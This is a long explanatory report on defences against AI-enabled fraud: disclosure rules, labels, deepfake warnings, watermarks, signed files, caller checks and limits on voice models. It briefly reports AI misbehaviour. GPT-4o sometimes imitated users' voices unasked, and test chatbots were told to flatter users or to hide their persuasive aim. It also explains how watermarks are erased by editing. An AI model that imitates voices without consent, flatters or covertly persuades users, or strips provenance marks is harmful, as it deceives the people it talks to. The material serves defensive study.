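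They also wrote that the effect does not make speech harder to understand, but some blog commenters who played their samples disagreed. One with slightly poor hearing found the strongest version almost too garbled to follow. Others found the voices grating or thought they sounded like a bad connection. These commenters are not a representative sample, but if listeners mistake the effect for a bad line, it doesn't tell them they are hearing an AI. A weaker effect would make the speech easier to understand, but more listeners would miss it. The elderly caller to a health line, who might gain most from a natural voice, is also more likely than most people to have trouble hearing a distorted one.

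The rule could also mislead listeners about people who have lost their voices and speak through a synthetic one. If their devices used the effect, listeners might conclude that no human was present, even though a person had chosen every word. Regulators could exempt these devices, but a fraudster could then use the same software to get an unmarked voice.

Schneier and Raghavan did not expect scammers to comply, but argued that the rule would still tell people what they were dealing with in most cases, because most AI speech would come from large companies' services. This is probably right, but the rule could make the remaining cases more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 calls come from people, 38 from honest AI agents and two from criminals' AI agents, all sounding natural. A natural voice then has a 60% chance of being human. If the honest agents adopt the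 effect, only 62 calls still sound natural, and about 97% of those are human. Listeners would no longer mistake the 38 honest agents for people, but they would have more reason to believe that the two criminal agents were human.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way about labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

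Whether a robotic voice would protect people also depends on how much less they would trust it. Schneier and Raghavan provided sound clips but did not run an experiment, and the other evidence is indirect. Anna, the AI recruiter in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, got good results, which suggests that an artificial-sounding voice need not ruin an honest service.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed British participants a deepfake of a witness blaming a politician for a hit-and-run crash. Participants were slightly more likely to believe the witness, and less likely to think the video was fake, when she had an Indian accent rather than a British one. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. If so, sounding artificial makes a speaker less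 convincing, but the difference was small and the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

### What disclosure costs honest users

The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales is a field experiment analysed by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) in *Machines versus Humans*. More than 6,200 customers received highly structured sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, so disclosed chatbots sold slightly less than inexperienced workers.

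Customers saw the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it was just as competent. Luo and colleagues therefore attribute the lost sales to prejudice against machines. But some of those sales may never have been an honest benefit, because the customer would have bought only out of a false belief that a person was recommending the product.

The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, which suggests that the loss may have shrunk as AI became familiar. Few applicants hung up after Anna disclosed that it was an AI, which is consistent with this. However, there was no version of Anna that did not disclose this for comparison, and job applicants have more reason to stay on the line than people who receive an unexpected sales call.

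A simple formula helps to compare these results. Let h₀ be the share of people who think they are dealing with a human when there is no disclosure, h₁ the share who think so when there is one, and D the amount by which that belief improves the outcome, such as sales or trust. Then

cost of disclosure = (h₀ − h₁) × D

Disclosure therefore has little downside if people already know they are dealing with AI, or if they don't care. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Even without a label, 98% to 99% knew that it was an AI, and a prominent label made no meaningful difference to how warmly they felt towards it. In a chat window in 2026, disclosure seems to have almost no downside because nearly everyone already knows they are talking to an AI.

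Disclosure can hurt the person disclosing more when AI works behind the scenes. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. It also describes research on news in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and their subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail. Disclosure therefore puts honest writers at a disadvantage to dishonest ones who stay silent, whereas a costly signal is useful only if it is easier for honest senders to send.

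### Labels that leave persuasion unchanged

People may be just as persuaded by a message when they know an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told each participant that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

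On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The experiment could have missed a small effect of the label, but not one that reduced persuasion by a fifth.

This label did change what people believed about the author. Without it, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With it, nearly 95% thought an AI had. In the formula, h₀ − h₁ was large and D was close to zero. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was also about equally persuasive with a label (13.1 points) and without one (12.6), but in that study the label could barely change what people believed.

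*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers some earlier studies that reached a different conclusion, with people judging arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change itself, which is better evidence. Their label described the AI as an expert, though, so a plainer one might have had more effect. They also found that older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

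The label corrected people's false beliefs about whether they were dealing with AI, and being persuaded by an accurate argument is not being deceived, so these results are not simply failures. For an honest service, such as a chatbot that corrects conspiracy theories, it is good that disclosure doesn't make the argument less persuasive. But the same result also means that a label offers little protection against misleading arguments.

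Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a stronger disclosure, which showed some participants both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal. This reduced the change in opinion to 6.3 points, about half the change without any disclosure. These participants also argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale.

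Disclosing a chatbot's aim seems to reduce its persuasiveness more than disclosing that it is an AI. But the experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and learning that a campaign had told its chatbot to conceal its purpose might put anyone off. The reduction is a drawback if the chatbot's claims are accurate, since a health service that disclosed its wish to increase vaccination might persuade fewer people. A fraudster can also lie about the chatbot's aim.

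Warnings about a chatbot's reliability have a similar limit. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had instructions to treat their actions as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less and see it as less objective. But the warning didn't make them less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to apologize or make amends.

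The researchers suggest that the chatbot influenced people by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change. Participants may also have accepted that the chatbot flattered users in general without thinking it had flattered them personally. In either case, lower trust ratings are a poor measure of how well the warnings protected people from the chatbot's influence.

### Warnings on deepfake videos

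In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that many people do not entirely disregard a video after being warned that it is fake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans saw a video of a fictional local official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. A general warning told people that deepfakes exist, while a specific one told them that this video was a deepfake.

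| Video | Believed in his guilt because of the video: no warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |

The figure was 10% in a control group that saw the real video with the confession drowned out by noise. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the people who had been warned and believed the deepfake was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

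Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and the story was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have taken the confession as part of the story they had to judge, despite the warning about the video. Someone who knows that a video is fake can still have other reasons to suspect the official, but these participants had almost no other information.

Two larger experiments by Spearing and colleagues, with 1,250 people in each, support the main finding. Everyone read an account of the crash, so a control group could judge the case without seeing the video. People who saw the deepfake after a specific warning were less convinced of the politician's guilt than those who saw it without one, but still more convinced than the control group. When the researchers combined the warning with a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions, the video still had about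 half the effect of a version with no warning in which a respected doctor appeared to make the accusation. This case was also fictional, and the warning called the content only "likely to be false".

Warnings can also damage trust in real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly described the real recording as a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it fell by 24 percentage points, which would help a guilty politician. The general warning made people less sure of guilt but no more likely to think the video was fake, so Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

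### Disclosure law in December 2026

Disclosure became a legal duty across the European Union on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July, postponed other parts of the Act but not this date. However, it gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

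The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must design chatbots and voice agents so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers are those who develop a system or put their name on it. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates on someone's behalf should also disclose whom it acts for, which could correct a false belief about identity as well.

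Deployers, meaning organizations and people who use AI professionally, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers who use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, so a bank that used AI to detect fear in its customers' voices would probably have to tell them.

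Providers can choose how to disclose, so a robotic voice is allowed but not required. But they must disclose clearly, and no later than the first interaction. This rules out one of the remedies in Luo and colleagues' study, which found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content in June 2026. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board have since judged the code adequate, so companies can follow it to show that they comply with the transparency rules. Breaking those rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

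These rules apply to many fraudsters. The Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so a criminal who makes deepfakes for a living must label them. But fraudsters are unlikely to comply, because someone who risks prison for fraud has little reason to fear an additional fine.

The duty on providers is more likely to affect criminals, because it applies to the tools they use. A fraudster who rents a compliant voice agent has to find a way around its built-in disclosure that it is an AI. But they could build their own agent from an open-weight model. Article 50 covers complete open-source AI systems, but not the providers of free models and other components that are not themselves systems.

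Some of the most common uses of AI in fraud fall outside the rules. The workers in scam compounds who sent targets messages drafted by ChatGPT would not have to disclose the use of AI, because a person reviews and sends each message, and romantic messages are not written to inform the public. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity do not have to label them either, even if they post them on social media.

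American states have passed narrower rules. The table covers four of the main ones, as the states enacted them.

| Law | Who must disclose | Likely effect on a fraudster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1001, in force since 2019 | Anyone who would otherwise use an online bot to deceive people about a purchase or a vote | Covers scam bots online but not phone calls, and fraud was already illegal |
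| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots, if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, with regular reminders for users they know are minors | Almost none, since a romance scammer does not openly offer a chatbot |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use | Almost none, for the same reason |
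| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers, when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals in some high-risk cases | A scammer's bot can deny being an AI |

The reminders in these laws will probably change little for most users, since people who open a companion app usually know that it is software. They may matter more for children, or for people who have talked to a chatbot for so long that they have begun to doubt what it is. Ibrahim and colleagues tested neither case, because their participants were adults who had a single short conversation. A bill in New York's 2025–2026 session, S9051B, sought instead to ban AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, which would change the product itself rather than add a label.

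## Watermarks, signed files and identity checks

Labels and spoken disclosures work only if people notice them, and a dishonest sender can leave them out. Other checks don't depend on whether a voice or document seems genuine, so they could keep working after people can no longer tell whether it is. A company can hide a signal in everything its model generates, a bank can digitally sign the documents it issues, and someone who gets a strange call can hang up and dial a number they already have.

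### Hiding a mark in sound or pictures

An audio watermark is a faint sound mixed into speech that listeners don't notice but software can find. Many recent systems use two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes a recording and a short message, such as a string of 16 ones and zeros, and produces the sound to add. The detector takes any recording and outputs an estimate of the message in it. Developers train the two together and damage the watermarked audio with compression, noise and echo before it reaches the detector, so that the generator learns to put the signal where it will survive. They also penalize the generator for changes that people would hear. Image watermarks can work in much the same way, with small changes to pixels instead of sound.

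An unmarked recording contains no message, so the bits the detector reads from it are more or less random. All 16 bits would match the expected message by chance in about one in 65,536 unmarked recordings. But compression may flip a couple of bits in a marked recording, so a practical detector has to allow some errors. If it allows up to two, about one in 480 unmarked recordings will pass. For a message of fixed length, allowing more errors increases the rate of false alarms.

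OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, to images in May 2026 and to supported audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The audio includes speech from GPT-Live. OpenAI also runs a web page where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to check whether it contains a signal from the company's tools.

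According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, finding a mark is evidence that OpenAI's tools processed the file, but finding none proves very little, because editing may have destroyed the mark or another company's model may have made the recording. The developer version of the checker accepts at most 60 seconds of audio.

An inaudible mark shouldn't make a voice assistant any worse for its users, so it is much easier to accept than a robotic voice. But someone who gets a suspicious call can't hear the mark either. They would have to record the call, upload the file and read the result, and by then the caller might already have their password. Checking a file for the mark is more useful to a journalist with a leaked recording or a bank reviewing a disputed call.

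### What survives compression and phone lines

Audio watermarks survive some kinds of compression much better than others. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), detectors found three existing watermarks 97% to 100% of the time after MP3 or AAC compression, but far less often after some neural codecs. These codecs use a neural network to summarize the speech and then re-create it, which can remove an inaudible watermark. Chernin and Fetaya note in *CRAW* (2026) that neural codecs and noise removal are now routine in storing and sending audio. Their watermark survives both better than earlier ones did, with about the same sound quality.

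Ordinary editing can also damage a watermark. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested AudioSeal, Meta's audio watermark, on ten-second clips and found that routine changes made the watermark substantially harder to detect. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, and none withstood them all. This standard is demanding because the test treated every distortion as an attempt to remove the watermark.

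Phone calls carry much less audio detail than music files, and many existing watermarks need higher-quality audio and at least a second of it. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CallShield*, built a mark that hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of phone-quality speech. Their detector read 98% of the bits correctly on clean speech and more than 90% after common phone distortions. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, found that their mark survived G.711, a standard codec for phone calls, but mostly disappeared under low-bitrate Opus, a codec common in internet calling. So a mark designed for phone lines can survive them, but it may not survive every route a call takes.

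Detectors also find watermarks that aren't there. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested several detectors on 1,000 unmarked recordings of real people. AudioSeal's detector flagged 4.3% of the recordings, and 79% after the researchers passed them through one neural codec eight times. Three other detectors flagged at most 1.6% under the same conditions. Few recordings go through a codec eight times, but even a 4.3% error rate would produce many false alarms for a phone company that checked every call.

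*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports that adding a watermark to genuine speech can mislead deepfake detectors, apparently because they have learned to treat watermarks as a sign of synthetic speech. This could help someone who wants to dismiss a real recording as fake. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, recommends using AudioSeal to flag suspicious content, not as definitive proof.

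### Counting words

A text watermark has to be a pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and several tokens would often do equally well. In the green-list method, which Stellman explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026), software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a new green list and red list for each token. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

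Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list and g the number of green tokens in the passage. A writer who doesn't have the key should use about γT green tokens. The test is

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, or how far the count typically varies by chance. If T is 200 and γ is 0.5, an unmarked passage should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If a passage has 130, z is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

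Short messages give much weaker evidence. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, z is 2.1 for a 50-token message and 8.5 for an 800-token one.

Changing one token weakens the watermark beyond that token, because it also changes the lists for the tokens that follow. Suppose each list depends on the four previous tokens, and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. Only about 24% of the tokens (0.75 to the fifth power) are then unchanged and still follow the same four tokens. The expected z for the 200-token passage falls from 4.2 to about 1, which could easily occur by chance.

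OpenAI's results for its text watermark, textGrain, show both effects. Rijo (2026) reported them in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of unmarked passages. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Marked passage | Detected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tokens, or about 150 words | 80% | 3.2 |
| 400 tokens, or about 300 words | 95% | 4.0 |
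| After a quarter of the words change | 17% | 1.4 |

Even after the edits, the detector was about twice as sensitive as the people who sorted real voices from clones in Barrington and colleagues' study. But its threshold was so strict that it missed five out of six edited passages. The first two rows are for text about psychology. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where the writer has fewer words to choose from.

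Claude's watermark uses a slightly different method, described in Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A model normally uses a random number to settle close choices between words. The watermarking software instead calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding words, so no group of words becomes more common overall. When Google DeepMind tried the technique on some of Gemini's answers, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant change. In measurements so far, the watermark has had almost no effect on interaction quality.

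A watermark also reveals little about deception. If a nurse has Claude translate her job application, the whole text will be marked because Claude chose every word. The same is true if a fraudster has Claude translate a fake job offer. Treating the mark as a sign of fraud would penalize the people who gain most from help with their English. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, it may change too little for the mark to be detectable.

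Watermark coverage also varies by region. OpenAI is adding its text watermark to ChatGPT in the European Union, partly to meet the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content, but has not made it the default elsewhere. So workers in a Southeast Asian scam compound would probably get unmarked text.

Most recipients couldn't check for a mark. OpenAI is limiting its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations at first, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). A public detector would also let a deceiver check whether a mark was gone. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and used to work at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking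 rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### A limit on how strong a mark can be

Better engineering can make watermarks more durable, but probably can't make them resist every attempt at removal. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, it is impossible to make a strong watermark, which is one that nobody with realistic computing power can erase without making the content noticeably worse.

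The first assumption is that an attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can produce any other good version. The proof works even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the watermarking method. Roughly, only a small share of all good versions of a text or picture can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would keep flagging unmarked work. Better AI models will probably make both assumptions easier to meet, since they are better at judging quality and making edits.

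The result doesn't rule out weaker watermarks. A mark can still withstand particular kinds of damage, such as MP3 compression or light editing, and can help catch people who don't try to remove it. Other researchers have proved that some marks are very hard to remove if the attacker's knowledge is limited in certain ways. The result also doesn't apply to digital signatures, because a forger has to create a valid signature rather than remove one.

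### What a missing mark means

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls are AI scams, and 4 of those 10 use watermarked voices. A perfect watermark detector would catch those 4, leaving 6 AI scams among the other 996 calls. The chance that an unmarked call is an AI scam would be 0.6%, compared with 1% for any call before the check. People who took a missing watermark as proof that the caller was human would be easier to fool than before.

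The 4 marked scams may also be hard to pick out. If 100 of the honest calls come from AI receptionists with the same watermark, the detector flags 104 calls, and fewer than 4% of them are scams. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked calls, it adds about 9 more false alarms. A mark may therefore be most useful to investigators, who can use it to identify the company whose service was used in a call they already know was fraudulent.

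### Signed files

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. To sign a photograph, a camera or program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as which tool made the picture and how it was edited. It then signs the record with a private key that nobody else has.

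Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, and recalculate the hash to see whether the picture has changed since. A digital certificate links the key to a named company.

The signature is very hard to forge but easy to lose. A platform that resizes or converts a photograph may drop the record, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI's checker then reports that no record is present, just as it does for a picture that never had one. OpenAI therefore puts both a signed record and a SynthID watermark in its images. The watermark is more likely to survive but, as OpenAI acknowledges, generally provides less context than the record.

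Signing AI-made images does little to stop forgers, who want to hide the record and can remove it. With genuine media, the signer wants the record to survive. For example, a bank could sign every statement it issues. Loan reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study found no sign of forgery in altered files whose numbers were consistent, but checking the bank's signature would have exposed those files immediately. In terms of the signalling model, signing takes the bank almost no effort, and better image generators don't make the signature easier to forge.

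Marking fakes requires cooperation from the people who make fakes, or at least from the companies whose tools they use. Proving that real media is real requires cooperation only from honest people, but a great many of them have to take part before a missing record means much. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs of damage, of which 20 are fake and unsigned:

| Genuine photographs with a signed record | Unsigned photographs | Share of unsigned photographs that are fake |
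| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 902 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 510 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 69 | 29% |

At 95%, the insurer could examine all 69 unsigned photographs by hand, but 49 of them would still come from honest customers, perhaps those with older phones.

A valid signature doesn't make a picture true either. Someone can stage the damage, or point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. Signing is more useful against the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a video with an intact signing record. But people might then become more suspicious of a witness who removed the record to stay anonymous.

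### Checking who is calling

A person on the phone usually has no file to inspect, but they can ask for something that a voice alone can't provide.

| Check | What an impostor needs to pass | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanging up and calling a known number | Control of the real person's phone line | The real person doesn't answer, or the victim is afraid to hang up |
| Family code word | The word | People forget it, forget to ask for it, or reveal it |
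| Caller authentication | A secret key or a trusted device | The two sides haven't set it up |
| Confirming through a second channel | Control of both channels | The caller chose the second channel |

A scammer with a perfect clone of a daughter's voice still doesn't have her phone or know the family's code word, so checks that rely on these don't weaken as AI voices improve. More persuasive AI could still weaken them by getting the victim to skip the check or reveal the code word. Many of the volunteers in Figueiredo and colleagues' trial gave sensitive information to an automated caller, so such a caller might be able to get a code word too.

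Calling back works because faking the number that appears on someone's phone is much easier than intercepting a call to that number. Calling back is also free, and Deborah Del Mastro would probably have kept her money if she had called her daughter. But a kidnapping story makes hanging up seem dangerous. In that case, someone else in the house could make the call.

A family code word lets someone check a caller's identity without hanging up. It should be something strangers can't find online, which rules out a pet's name. A relative who really is in trouble may forget it, so a wrong answer is a reason to call back rather than proof of fraud.

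Confirming a request for money through a second channel helps only if the person who receives the request chooses the channel. The Arup employee's video call seemed to confirm the written message, but the fraudsters controlled both.

### Letting the phone do the checking

Phone companies in the United States sign some calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts vouches for it at one of three levels, but the signature doesn't identify the person speaking, and older networks often drop it. Rabhi and colleagues cite figures showing that 25% of calls at the middle level and 33% at the lowest are robocalls.

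Their own system, CallShield, works more like an automatic code word. Two phones share a secret key in advance, and during a call they exchange messages hidden in the sound. One phone sends a challenge, and the other combines it with the key and returns the result, without sending the key. The first phone does the same calculation and compares the answers. Because each call has a new challenge, a recording of an old call doesn't help an impostor.

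CallShield authenticated more than 99% of callers on clean audio and over 95% under common distortions, and accepted no attackers who lacked the key. The process took 63 seconds on average. A bank could set up CallShield with regular customers, but it can't authenticate a stranger. At a 5% failure rate, it would fail to authenticate 50 of every 1,000 honest callers.

Hao and colleagues' system checks for a moving human mouth. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, picks up the echoes from the lips and jaw, and uses them to watermark the outgoing speech. A cloned voice played through a loudspeaker has no matching mouth movements. The researchers tested the system with 22 people and eight kinds of phone, and it added less than a fifth of a second of delay.

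A human fraudster using their own voice would presumably pass this test. The test would also exclude people who speak through a synthetic voice because of a disability, who are among those who benefit most from voice cloning.

Using the voice itself as a password is a worse idea. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research and finds no support for the claim that everyone has a unique, stable voiceprint. Voices vary with emotion, age and recording conditions, so software that recognizes speakers well on a benchmark may do much worse elsewhere. Voice passwords also become less secure as cloning improves, because a clone imitates the voice being checked.

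Even reliable identity checks would prevent only some fraud, because most of the money that British victims are tricked into transferring goes to the person they meant to pay. Someone in an online romance may be unable to check who the other person is by calling a known number or asking someone else.

### AI that listens for scams

The language skills that let a model run a scam call can also help it detect one. Rabhi and colleagues describe several systems that follow a live conversation and warn the user if the caller asks for sensitive information or seems to be following a scam script. One worked well in simulations, but its results depended on how the researchers worded the model's instructions. Sending every call to a remote server also seriously compromises privacy, which running the model on the phone would avoid.

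False alarms matter here too. Suppose the software catches 90% of scam calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 1,000 calls with 10 scams, it would catch 9 scams and flag about 10 honest calls. At that rate, users might tolerate a brief warning, but not software that hung up for them.

Simulations show whether a model can recognize a scam, but they don't measure whether its user loses money. The closest evidence comes from Figueiredo and colleagues, who found that people disclosed much less after receiving a strong warning before the call. A warning that appears just as the caller asks for a password might work better, but it would have to overcome the victim's existing trust in the caller's voice.

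Defenders can also use a natural voice to waste scammers' time, as O2 does with Daisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human scammer works eight hours a day and spends 20 minutes on each real target, which allows 24 conversations. If a quarter of the calls reach AI decoys and last 40 minutes each, the scammer reaches only about 14 real targets, 40% fewer. A more lifelike decoy would probably hold the scammer for longer, so better voices make this use of deception more valuable to the public. The benefit shrinks if the scammer is also a machine.

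## Limiting what a model can do and who can use it

Watermarks and identity checks leave the AI system unchanged. A developer can also leave out an ability, train the model to refuse some requests, or choose who can use it. These limits also affect honest users and may reduce honest use more than misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They argue that limiting what AI can do is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it.

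### When a limit is worth its cost

Let H be the total harm that people do with a capability and B the total benefit that honest users get from it. If a limit blocks a share h of the harm and a share u of the benefit, it is worth having when

hH > uB

Some voice systems can speak only in voices the developer has chosen. This makes it harder to imitate particular people, but it does not hinder scams that work in any voice. It also prevents people who have lost their speech from using these systems to sound like themselves.

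Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice service enables $10 million of fraud a year and is worth $20 million to honest users. Imitating particular people's voices accounts for 10% of the fraud and 2% of the value to honest users.

| Rule | Harm prevented | Honest value lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preset voices only | $1.0m | $0.4m | $0.6m |
| Preset voices, plus copies with the speaker's consent | $0.95m | $0.1m | $0.85m |
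| No voice service at all | $10m | $20m | −$10m |

The second row assumes that the consent check stops 95% of the harm from imitation and turns away a quarter of the honest people who want a copy.

Fraudsters may also switch to another tool. If 70% of the blocked harm happens anyway, allowing only preset voices prevents just $0.3 million of fraud, which no longer justifies losing $0.4 million of honest value. The consent rule prevents slightly less fraud but costs only $0.1 million, so it is still worthwhile. (This assumes that honest users who are turned away don't switch. If they switch just as easily, the limit makes little difference to anyone.)

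Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. The FBI's figure for scams in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble was just over $5 million in 2025, which suggests that the recorded harm is fairly small. A limit aimed at this harm therefore needs to burden honest users very little.

### Preset voices

A speech model that has learned from many speakers can potentially imitate any of them, or the person it is talking to. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) lists unauthorized voice generation among the model's main risks. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked.

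OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak only in a few preset voices, made with voice actors. As a second safeguard, a separate program compared the model's speech with the chosen voice in real time and cut the model off if the two stopped matching. OpenAI reported that this program caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. In English, about one alarm in 25 was false.

The check could work this well because it only had to recognize a short list of permitted voices, not whom the model was imitating. A list of forbidden voices would have had to include nearly everyone alive. No similar check exists for facts, because no developer can list all the true statements a model is allowed to make.

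GPT-Live, the full-duplex model that replaced GPT-4o's voice mode in July 2026, launched in ChatGPT with nine preset voices. OpenAI turned off its system-level safeguards and had testers try to make the model misbehave. In early rounds, they found that it already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation "by default", so OpenAI concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish how many attempts the testers made or how many of those attempts failed.

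### Looser limits for developers

OpenAI loosened the limits when it let other companies build on the model. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published on 10 September, announced more preset voices, support for phone calls, and custom voices for customers who applied through the sales team. OpenAI later added a tool that creates a voice from a written description.

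| Date | What OpenAI allowed | Imitating a particular person | Posing as a stranger from a bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | Nine preset voices in ChatGPT | Blocked | Not blocked by the choice of voices |
| September 2026 | Phone calls and more voices for developers | Blocked, except for approved custom voices | Easier, because the model can take part in phone calls |
| Later in 2026 | Voices made from a description | Forbidden, but a loose likeness may be possible | Easier, because the voice can suit the story |

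The September release has clear benefits for honest uses. The language-learning company Speak told OpenAI that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, giving them more time to think. Yelp, whose agent answers restaurants' phones, said callers had begun to speak in fuller, more natural sentences. OpenAI chose these customers' comments for its announcement, so they probably show the product at its best.

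Speak benefited from better timing, which works equally well in any voice, so a language tutor loses almost nothing by being limited to preset voices. But better timing also helps scam callers, and restricting voices doesn't prevent that.

Restricting phone access is a more targeted limit. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company has to enable outgoing calls separately for each organization that wants GPT-Live to dial numbers directly. This can hinder a fraudster who phones strangers without affecting a restaurant that only takes bookings. It still inconveniences a clinic that phones patients with reminders. The rule also covers only calls placed through OpenAI's direct connection, and customers can instead relay a call's audio through their own software.

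OpenAI's tool for creating voices from descriptions is open to all its API customers and needs no recording. Customers can specify a voice's age, accent, pitch, texture and pace, and save up to 100 voices per organization. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, public figure or fictional character. It also tells customers to disclose to listeners that the speech is AI-generated.

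One of OpenAI's sample voice descriptions begins "A calm, reassuring adult voice for a customer support assistant". A fraudster posing as a bank's security department would want the same voice. OpenAI cannot tell from the description how the voice will be used, so it cannot block the fraudster's request without also blocking a bank's.

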